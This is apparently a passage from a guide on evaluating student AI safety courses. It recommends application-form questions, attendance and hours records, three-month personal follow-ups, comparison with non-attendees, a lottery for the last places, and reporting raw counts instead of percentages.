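AIS Collab Germany recommended a follow-up survey after three months and a template in which participants plan their next steps. Both are cheap. A group could add a few other records without creating much extra work:

1. **Before the course:** the application form asks what the applicant would do about their interest in AI safety if the group had no place for them. The answer is more reliable than a guess made after eight pleasant evenings. The form also asks for permission to write to them later.
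2. **First and last sessions:** participants answer the same short question on paper.
3. **During the course:** the organisers record how many people they accepted, how many came at least once and how many finished.
4. **Every week:** organisers and facilitators note their hours in a shared spreadsheet, including preparation.
5. **Three months later:** someone writes personally to everyone the group accepted, including those who never came. The message asks what they have read, joined, applied for or worked on since, and whether they have decided against the field.

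A well-informed "no" to the last question counts as a legitimate result, which takes some pressure off both sides. The group can also write to people who never came and compare their answers with the participants'. These people were probably less keen from the start, so a difference in favour of the participants would overstate the effect of the course. But if they are just as likely to have joined a project or begun a thesis, the course probably changed little. One course is too small for this comparison, so a group would need to pool several semesters or join with others that ask the same questions.

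A group with many more suitable applicants than places could judge its effect better by drawing lots for the last ten or so places and following up everyone in the draw. Applicants who won a place and those who didn't would then differ only by chance, which is not true of any existing comparison of these groups.

A personal message should get more replies than the German survey did, since a student group may have only twenty people to write to and the facilitator knows most of them. If the course runs in spring, three months later is the summer holidays, so the message can wait until early September, when it can also mention that the group needs facilitators. The group should publish full counts, such as "5 of the 11 people who replied, out of 20 accepted", and leave out the percentage.
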